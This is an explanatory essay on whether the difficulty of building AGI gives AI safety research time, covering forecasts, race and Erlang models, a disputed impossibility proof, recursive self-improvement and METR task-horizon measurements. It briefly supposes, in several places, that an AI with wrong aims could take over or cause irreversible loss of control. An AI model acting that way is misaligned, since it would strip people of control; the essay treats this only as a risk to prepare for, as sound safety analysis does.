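# Does time favour AI safety research? How hard AGI is to build, and what that means for strategy

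## The argument that a hard AGI problem gives safety research time

AI safety research is work meant to make advanced artificial intelligence do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe. Its technical core, alignment research, is the study of what aims a system acquires in training and whether they match those its makers intended. Many in the field expect AI to become capable enough at some point that nobody could reverse a serious failure, and they want the safety work to be ready before then. One argument is that this point is far off because human-level AI is hard to build, so safety researchers have time for projects that take ten years or more to produce results.

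The system at the deadline is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems against it from 0% to 100%, using tests that psychologists give to people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems tested in 2025 fall short because this standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and they were strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Some industry leaders use a looser standard, or none. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither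 gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but once in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered. Ord prefers to plan around transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation. Such AI might double the rate of technological progress, make half of all people permanently unemployable, or be able to take over if its aims were wrong. He chooses this threshold because plans that come to fruition after such a change will probably be seriously disrupted, so people want results before it.

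A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, though in conversation people often give a single year. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, and it could be fast even if AGI arrives late. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever aims those systems have. It brings AGI closer, while safety research is meant to prepare for its arrival.

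### The premises

With those terms in place, the argument is short:

1. AGI still needs hard steps, and those steps will take many years.
2. Safety research gains more from those years than its own task grows during them.
3. Nothing else that happens in the meantime cancels the gain.
4. So the field can invest in slow work.

Ord's examples of slow work include founding a research field, building an organisation, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, training students and advancing through a government career. Most of these would achieve less over the next three years than quicker work, because their benefits take time to compound.

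Showing that AGI is far away would establish only one of the argument's three premises. That premise depends on the remaining steps being slow, which does not follow from their being hard. Enough money and talent can solve a hard problem quickly, and an easy one can go unsolved for decades because nobody wants the answer. The premise about safety research depends on whether the field's knowledge keeps up with the systems it studies. If its knowledge doubles while those systems become three times as hard to understand, the field has lost ground. The third premise, that nothing else cancels the gain, covers everything outside the laboratory, such as who eventually builds AGI and how carefully.

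### A version from 2022

A writer using the name harsimony set out the optimistic case on 15 May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, in *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. The post claims that AI will pose no existential risk in the next 10 to 20 years. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or some equally permanent loss.)

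Relatively simple models could already handle a wide array of tasks, so harsimony argued that companies could build satisfactory products without sophisticated agents, systems that pursue goals on their own over many steps. Harsimony saw the danger in those agents. Firms would keep to foundation models, large neural networks that learn from broad data and then serve many uses. These would improve for a while through more data, better training and specialised hardware, until data ran short. Even before then, the market would favour smaller, faster models that are easier to audit, and companies would produce them by distillation, which means training a small model to copy a large one. Adoption would be slow because industries change their practices slowly. The tools would gradually gain autonomy and might eventually become dangerous, but harsimony could not see this path leading to high risk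 within a decade or so.

harsimony wrote up the argument because it bears on strategy. If danger were near, researchers would have to consider dropping movement building, trading goodwill for influence and gambling on approaches that might work quickly. People who need more than a decade to have an impact would have less reason to join. harsimony also had in mind the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take a drastic step alone, and whoever most overrates the step takes it against the judgement of the group as a whole.

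In a reply further down the page, harsimony drew practical advice from the argument. Ideally, some researchers would act as if timelines were really short and "roll the dice" on alignment work that could succeed within a few years. Most, though, could safely plan 10 to 20 years ahead and work on slow projects such as building up the movement and its infrastructure. Harsimony also advised newcomers to assume they will have time to make a difference.

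Nearly all of this is about how long AGI will take, and the reasons for expecting a long wait are mostly commercial, because companies will not need dangerous agents and so will not hurry to build them. The only technical reason is the shortage of data. One commenter argued from technical difficulty alone. Evolution may have produced general intelligence through an extremely unlikely accident, and since only creatures with general intelligence can wonder about it, the fact that humans exist does not show that the accident was likely. An AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee might then still be enormously far from human level. The same commenter conceded that general intelligence could just as well be easy to reach by brute force, because humans would exist in that case too. The argument is therefore a reason to take very late dates seriously, but it does not rule out early ones.

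### What the commenters objected to

Commenters immediately challenged the commercial reasoning. One wrote that labs were already explicitly pursuing AGI and finding the money for it, regardless of what simpler models might earn. Another thought the decision would depend on price. Labs would build AGI for the prestige if it cost $100 million, but a single $1 billion project would be less likely to get funding if the $100 million models had failed to sell. Later events have contradicted this second argument. In January 2025, in a passage that Ord quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would cost at least tens of billions of dollars and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

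In a long comment, a user, apparently rvnnt, objected to the forecast that no AI will pose an existential risk within ten years. The user argued that the forecast has to hold for every lab, and for techniques nobody has invented yet, because one lab that is a bit too incautious, or mistaken about its own safety, is enough to create the risk. More computing power applied to existing methods might produce a dangerous AI. If it did not, the user thought ten years was ample time for new methods, since in 2012 deep learning had barely got going and DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games, did not yet exist.

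This objection seriously weakens a forecast that rests on companies' preferences, since one company with different preferences is enough to make it wrong. It has less effect on a forecast that rests on difficulty. If AGI depends on an insight that nobody has, the incautious lab lacks it too, and adding more labs only raises the rate at which people look for it. In this respect, the hard-problem version of the argument is stronger than the version in harsimony's post.

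Both versions are open to the objection that catastrophe may not need AGI. One commenter argued that competent, autonomous services acting together could be enough, citing the "comprehensive AI services" picture, in which many narrower systems do the work that others imagine a single agent doing. harsimony mostly agreed, and answered that the real disagreement was about when such changes would come. But this concession weakens the argument more than the reply suggests. If systems short of AGI can do irreversible harm, safety research has only until the first such system arrives, and the hard steps remaining before AGI give it no extra time.

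Other commenters doubted that AI tools would remain only tools. They argued that a model that raises productivity also raises the productivity of people who build models, as when programmers use the coding assistant Copilot to write the next Copilot. They also noted that new abilities kept appearing unpredictably as models grew, and that Google's PaLM had improved sharply with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. DeepMind's Gato, a system trained to predict sequences, could behave like an agent once its predictions included actions. These commenters were right about the direction of the technology. The leading companies did not follow the path harsimony described, towards small specialised tools. By September 2026, the system Brockman had in mind when he spoke of the AGI era was a general model. AGI Society reports that it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which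 tests how well an agent explores unfamiliar environments and works out goals without instructions, and 99.9% when the test setup preserved its reasoning between requests. The claim about risk will take longer to settle, because the 10 to 20 years it covers, counted from May 2022, end between 2032 and 2042.

Participants also disagreed about what people in AI safety believed. harsimony supposed that most of them would agree with the post. One commenter agreed, adding that there was far from a consensus on optimism either. Another put existential risk over the next decade or so at perhaps 50% or more and asked for surveys instead of speculation. The best survey anyone found was a year old and did not ask about the next decade. Two participants bet $100 at even odds on whether fewer than half of respondents to a future survey would give more than a 10% chance to AI takeover or a similar irreversible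 loss of control by 2032.

In that exchange, two people estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if transformative AI came within ten years. One said about 25% and the other about 20%, and both said this was higher than their estimate without that condition. Both therefore assumed that more time means less danger. Hardly anyone in the thread argued for this assumption. harsimony came closest, saying that a longer horizon gives the field more time to grow.

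### How "long" came to mean 10 to 20 years

A timeline of 10 to 20 years for advanced AI was considered short before ChatGPT but is now often considered long. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), an essay that Ord quotes. She recalls that people with short timelines used to think extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. In 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance of it arriving by 2036. Today, many people considered to have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. Ord cites medians of 2030 and 2045 from two well-known forecasters at opposite ends of the debate, though for different milestones.

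In the 2010s, people with short timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years and took this as a reason to start at once, because safety research, security at AI companies and international agreement could all take years or decades. The same span is now used as a reason for patience. Both views can be right, since slow projects have to start early to finish at all, but the earlier view left no time to spare. Because 10 to 20 years has been treated as both short and long, anyone who says that timelines are long should give a number.

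A reader of the essay's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that what counts as a long timeline had shortened only among people Toner knew in technology circles. The reader reported that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and the physicists had laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The physicists may not have known the latest AI or, as the reader suggested, the technologists may not have known physics.

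### Three questions that come apart

Discussions like the one under harsimony's post tend to merge three questions that need separate answers: how much time is left, whether extra time improves the odds, and what researchers should do.

harsimony showed as much in a companion post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*. Imagine a researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon, and equally convinced that no approach can lower the chance of it soon. Quick projects are then useless by assumption. The researcher does better to begin a large, slow one, even though catastrophe will probably cut it short, because only in the unlikely world with more time can any work matter. This is the same advice as before, slow work and field building, and it now rests on the opposite belief about time. rvnnt had made the point in passing: what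 counts is the probability of each timeline together with what a given strategy would achieve in it, and a person with no promising plan for short timelines may sensibly work on longer ones while thinking them less likely.

A commenter pointed out a weakness in the companion post's argument. Nobody can be confident that near-term approaches are hopeless, because hardly anyone has tried them. harsimony did not think they were hopeless either, and recommended funding a mixture of projects.

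Someone can just as coherently expect a long wait and still put extra effort into fast work, as a hedge against AI arriving while the world is least prepared. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more of this hedging.

A long wait for AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify slow work. The remaining question is whether time helps at all. The two commenters who gave figures of 20% and 25% assumed that it does.

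### A race between two finish times

A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate what the assumption requires. Suppose safety research finishes when somebody has a method good enough to make AGI safe, and AGI research finishes when somebody builds AGI. The two finish times are independent and exponentially distributed, which means each project's chance of finishing in the next month stays the same until it finishes. Also suppose safety research takes 15 years on average and AGI research takes 10.

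In any short stretch of time, then, safety finishes at a rate of 1/15 per year and AGI at a rate of 1/10 per year. Whenever the first of them finishes, the odds that it is safety are 1/15 to 1/10, or 2 to 3, so safety wins the race with probability 0.40. With S for safety's mean and A for AGI's, the general formula is

P(safety first) = (1/S) / (1/S + 1/A) = A / (A + S).

Now let AGI turn out to be twice as hard.

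| Mean time to AGI | Mean time to safety | Chance that safety finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | 0.40 |
| 20 years | 15 years | 0.57 |
| 20 years | 20 years | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 30 years | 0.40 |

A harder AGI problem helps safety research only to the extent that the safety problem does not get harder too. If the safety problem is unchanged, the extra decade raises the chance that safety research finishes before AGI is built from 0.40 to 0.57. If the safety problem also gets somewhat harder and takes 20 years on average, part of that gain remains. If its average time doubles along with AGI's, the gain disappears.

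The exponential form is unrealistic because it implies that a decade of unsuccessful research leaves a field no closer to its goal. A model that allows some progress to accumulate splits safety research into two consecutive stages, each taking 7.5 years on average. Safety's chance of finishing first is then 0.33 if AGI takes 10 years on average and 0.53 if it takes 20, but it falls back to 0.33 if safety's stages also double in length. This return to the starting figure occurs with any distribution, because multiplying both finish times by the same factor does not change which comes first.

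In this model, delaying AGI also has a fairly weak effect on the chance that safety research finishes first. If safety research takes 15 years on average, AGI would have to take 135 years on average for safety to finish first nine times out of ten. Even if AGI takes 20 years on average, the exponential distribution gives a 39% chance that it arrives within the first ten, which is a problem for anyone who plans a 15-year project around that average.

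The same arithmetic can test the premise that nothing else cancels the gain. Suppose developers are certain to use a finished safety method if AGI is 10 years away on average, but an extra decade brings in more careless developers, and the chance that whoever builds AGI uses the method falls to 70%. The chance that the method is both finished in time and used is then 0.57 times 0.70, or 0.40, which is the same as with the shorter wait, even though the amount of safety work needed hasn't grown.

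How much safety research gains from the difficulty of AGI therefore depends largely on why AGI is hard. A shortage of chips or electricity would delay AGI far more than it would delay conceptual work on alignment. A missing idea about how minds learn might delay both, since researchers can hardly make a system safe before they know what kind of system it will be.

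## Why building AGI might be slow, and why it might not

People who expect a long wait for AGI disagree about why. Some think researchers still lack basic ideas about intelligence, some think no computer could learn human-like behaviour from data in a practical amount of time, and others think each improvement will cost more than the last. Those who expect AGI soon point to the large amounts of money and computing power going into the field. All of these views have testable implications, and some of the evidence was available by late 2026.

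### Missing ideas

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that AGI might be slow to build because important ideas are missing. It defines AGI as a system that affects the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using what it learns to build powerful artefacts. On the "conceptual AGI" view, people will first build such a system by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent (training a network through many small corrections), search and universal computation. New ideas depend largely on great thinkers, and many have to come in order because each builds on the last. Adding researchers barely speeds this up, partly because the newcomers tend to think alike and many of them are extending or varying existing ideas.

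The writer believes, though not very strongly, that some ideas needed to build AGI are still missing, and has almost no sense of how many. To model this, the writer suggests starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions and then stretching it to allow for changes in the number of people doing original research.

An Erlang distribution gives the total time for k steps that must follow one another. In any given month, researchers have the same chance of finishing the step they are on. If they finish steps at a rate of r per year, one step takes 1/r years on average and k steps take k/r. Each step has a variance of 1/r², and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation of the total is √k/r. The chance that all k steps are finished within t years is

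1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The part after the minus sign is the chance that researchers have finished fewer than k steps by then. With k = 1, the whole formula is the exponential distribution from the race between safety and AGI.

If the average wait for AGI is 20 years and one step remains, r is 1/20 and the chance of AGI within five years is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. If the average wait is the same but five steps remain, each step takes four years on average, so rt is 1.25 and the chance falls to about 1%.

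| Steps remaining | Average time per step | Standard deviation of the total | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 22% | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 10 years | 14 years | 9% | 26% | 91% |
| 5 | 4 years | 9 years | 1% | 11% | 97% |

All three rows have the same mean but support quite different plans. Someone who is sure of the five steps can almost ignore the next five years. They should also be nearly certain that AGI will arrive within 40 years, since a long chain of steps makes both very early and very late dates less likely.

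But nobody is sure that five steps remain, which is why the post refers to a mixture. Suppose each step takes four years on average, and one, five and nine remaining steps are equally likely. The average wait is still 20 years, but the chance of arrival within five years is 24%, slightly more than in the one-step model. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case in which a single step remains. Missing ideas are therefore a reason to discount the near future only if there is some confidence that several are missing, and the post offers little evidence of that beyond a look at what current systems lack. It estimates a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in about the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075.

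Many people tell the writer that they see no remaining obstacles to AGI. The writer replies that somebody still has to do the engineering, just as a bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing is stopping it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the example of animal husbandry, where breeders succeeded without understanding how their animals worked internally. The writer accepts the example but points out that breeders began with animals that evolution had already optimised, while AI developers have no such starting point. The writer would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were altering copies of human brains.

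Others say that the field needs just one more ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a system learns by competing with itself. The writer thinks this mistakes one example of an idea for its most powerful form. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games through self-play, but self-play in children and in evolution is much richer.

According to the post, a large language model has fixed, partial concepts. It can combine them in new ways, but the concepts don't grow or change to fit a new context, and the model needs far more data than a person to acquire them. The writer also doubts that performing well shows understanding. A person who talks sensibly about category theory can usually recognise the same structure elsewhere and modify it, but a model that produces the same sentences may not be able to. So when a model does something impressive, people should raise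 their estimate of the model's abilities and also conclude that the feat took less general intelligence than they had thought.

That second adjustment is reasonable once or twice. But if people make it every time, no achievement can count against the view, so someone needs to set tests for it in advance. In the comments, the writer eventually named some things that AI would not do soon: invent, on its own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own; do insightful science on its own; or match current language models using 300 times less training data. A commenter proposed a sharper test, which was whether a system trained on no human mathematics could solve more than 95% of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The writer agreed that this would be "really crazy to see" but would be much less sure what to make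 of a 25% score.

### Growing inputs

In an interview that the post quotes, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year now than it was in the past. Nobody knows how much computing power, money and labour AGI will take. But Shulman says that the computing power used for machine learning has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of the history of AI, so developers now get through more of the range of possible amounts each year.

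*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Suppose AGI requires somewhere between the present amount and a trillion times more, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely. The range contains twelve factors of ten, so at one a year, the chance of reaching the required amount in any given year is about 8%. If effective compute took four years to grow tenfold, the annual chance would be 2%. If investment stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the annual chance would be about 5%.

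On this account, the danger is greatest while spending is rising, and anything that stops that growth also delays AGI. The account would be disproved if computing power grew by several more factors of ten and the same abilities were still missing, because a lack of computing power could not then be the reason they were missing.

The post accepts this logic only if every necessary input is growing, and it argues that one input, the number of great thinkers working on the nature of intelligence, has risen only somewhat. Genewein and colleagues cite contrary evidence that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small changes that add up, few of them breakthroughs. This is good evidence that ordinary research can make a known kind of system more efficient. It is less relevant to whether ordinary research can produce a new kind, because efficiency studies measure how much compute a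 system needs to reach a level of performance that an earlier system had already reached.

Enthusiasts for scaling often cite computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use a lot of computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. The post argues that clever algorithms still matter, contrary to what some conclude from this lesson, because somebody has to find the general methods.

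Shulman argues that people could build AGI even if the ideas never come. Evolution produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so with enough computing power, people could run an artificial evolution large enough to find it again. The post's writer broadly agrees but does not expect this soon, and predicts that a first attempt would produce basically nothing, with the simulated creatures getting little further than the abilities their designers had built in. More detailed physics, or a search over many possible worlds, might fix this, but both need even more computing power. The shortcuts meant to reduce the computing needed may cut off exactly the paths that led to intelligence. Evolution also needs many generations in sequence, and finding a way around that would itself be a conceptual advance.

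These replies make brute-force evolution a poor basis for predicting that AGI will come early, but it still sets an upper limit on how hard AGI can be to build. If computing power keeps growing for long enough, a missing idea delays AGI but cannot prevent it. That limit would be much higher if intelligence evolved through a lucky accident, as a commenter on harsimony's post imagined.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

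In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues went further and announced, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a formal proof that creating human-level AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. This means that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up. If they were right, AGI would never arrive by this route.

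In a task called AI-by-Learning, an engineer can draw as many examples of human behaviour as needed, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a set length, that produces acceptable behaviour more often than random guessing would. The margin over guessing may be small, as long as it does not shrink too quickly as the descriptions of situations get longer, and the engineer need not find such a program every time.

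The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a machine for one task would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard task here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with a source of examples and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every example perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to say which is true. A machine that solved AI-by-Learning would make this possible, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the program it found did better than a coin flip. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning must be too.

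Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof's assumption about the data. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples drawn from human behaviour, but in their proof the examples may come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is a highly structured special case. Human chess players' moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A machine could learn from human data but not from the artificial distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case the reduction would fail. The proof therefore shows only that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

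Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of its type are hard in the worst case.

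A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images easily because their design suits the structure of images, and somebody might find a design that suits human behaviour equally well. One possible repair starts from the claim that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose output nobody can learn to predict from examples. But people do long calculations on paper, and if the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy again.

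Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. But the bar in AI-by-Learning is low enough that existing systems are relevant evidence, because language models predict human writing far better than chance. The theorem concerns what happens as situations get ever longer, so no single system can refute it, but anyone who applies it to real human data has to explain why its barrier has not shown up yet. The proof can therefore be set aside as a reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

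### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

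The essay draws on a model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to reach a given ability falls. A gain in efficiency affects later gains in two ways. It changes how hard the next ideas are to find, usually for the worse, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI contributes more to research. Economists express such effects as elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Call the total elasticity E:

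E = (direct effect of efficiency on further progress) + (effect of efficiency on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on further progress).

Without additional people or chips, progress speeds up if E is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and E stays constant, each later doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the previous one. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, then take about 20 years at E = 0.8, 10 years at E = 1, and just under 6 years at E = 1.2. At E = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which is what an intelligence explosion means mathematically.

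In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so whether progress sustains itself depends on how much AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that Epoch AI, a research group, computes from many benchmarks. They find that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, though it has been rising. That falls short by a factor of less than two, compared with Naam's 5 to 10, so the estimated gap depends heavily on which measurements are used.

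In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that Naam also argues that AI automates only short stretches of research, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing, and that as of September there was no sign of acceleration. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had in fact accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more than the last.

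In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added figures on the length of tasks AI can handle inside AI companies, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80% success rate, the task length extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times what Google measured. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, expects a weaker kind of self-improvement. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but meets growing friction as systems become more complex.

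The feedback could weaken if there are too few people with good research judgement, too little data, or too few chips for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether additional researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Their two versions of the model gave opposite answers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that general superintelligence would also need slow interaction with the real world, which faster thinking cannot speed up. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot head for infinity unless the time taken by each cycle of the loop quickly shrinks towards zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation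 that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the possible bottlenecks. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the best reply to Naam in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He argues that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and that AI research is such a field. A company can measure whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better without knowing why. On this view, even the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, looks like a recombination of known parts. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have put the design together two years before its publication in 2017.

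Cindy Wu, writing on X, objected that most of the work of making AGI is choosing a measure that a system cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers with examples of measures: how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can arrive at general relativity. Patel also cites an experiment with the student Jerry Han that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so AI systems that do research might be able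 to as well.

There is also direct evidence of acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. According to Smith, METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This evidence weakens Naam's claim that nothing is accelerating. It does not settle whether E exceeds 1, because a new tool such as a coding agent can double the pace of research once without making the next doubling any easier.

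Further measurements could help show which side is right. If Naam is right, companies will keep up their pace only by spending more and more, and the length of real tasks that AI can do will fall further behind its benchmark results. If Patel is right, progress will keep speeding up even when spending and chip supplies do not.

Even if Naam is completely right, safety researchers would have less time than it may seem. He argues against a sudden explosion, but he still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. AGI can arrive through steady growth in chips and investment with E well below 1. A weak feedback loop would lengthen the takeoff rather than the time before AGI arrives.

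### Solved problems and missing ideas

AI's results in mathematics are the best evidence so far on whether hard intellectual problems need ideas that current systems cannot produce. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. It proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. An AI-assisted proof, checked by computer, settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. Patel counts hundreds of important results, some on questions that leading experts had worked on for decades.

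Problems that had long defeated experts could often be solved by connecting methods from distant fields and persisting through a very large number of attempts, without the new concept that it was natural to think they needed before 2026. The results also count against the post's account of language models. The writer expected them to stop recognising new analogies at a point well within human reach, but much of what these systems did was find useful connections between fields.

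These results do not show that AI can pass the tests the writer set. People chose the problems and had already defined the concepts used to state them. The systems had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they did not show that AI can learn efficiently from little data or rebuild mathematics without human examples. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord sees hardly any sign so far that AI can pose powerful questions or open up deep new areas of mathematics.

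Patel reverses this argument, pointing out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. A proof without new concepts gives mathematicians only part of what they want, because they also want understanding. AI companies want a recipe that works, so the equivalent of grinding through conjectures would be enormously valuable to them.

That argument is persuasive for any advance that developers can reach by gradual improvement. A measured score can guide a search only if a half-finished idea already scores better than none. Attention met this condition, since researchers found it useful before anyone built a transformer. If one of the missing ideas doesn't improve the score until all its parts are in place, an AI system that tries millions of variations will have no more guidance than a person. Nobody knows whether any ideas are still missing or, if so,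 which kind they are.

The Erlang model can show how much this matters. Five steps averaging four years each gave a 1% chance of AGI within five years. If AI systems do the thinking and cut the average step to one year, the steps still have to follow one another, but the average wait falls from 20 years to five, and the chance of AGI within five years rises to 56%. The gain will be smaller if each step also requires a long training run to test whether the idea works, because faster thinking does not shorten the run.

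## What forecasts and measured progress say about the time left

In late 2026, informed estimates of the time left before advanced AI ran from about a year to several decades, but the forecasters were often predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expected an AI able to take over AI research to arrive in 2027. In March 2026, Toby Ord forecast transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In April and May, for its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster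 2047.

Definitions explain only part of this spread. The AI Futures Project also forecast top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is, if anything, higher than the panel's, yet the group gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. People who expect AGI this soon rely heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

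### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system would have a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

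GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, so this does not mean GPT-5 worked alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

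METR first estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Progress since 2024 has been faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated four and a half. A horizon of 16 hours has to double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which would take two years and four months if each doubling takes four months, or about four years if each takes seven.

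Epoch AI tested whether such acceleration was real by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of four measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Its tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times METR uses know as little about the background as a new hire would. AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal work suggests that the gap in performance can be very large.

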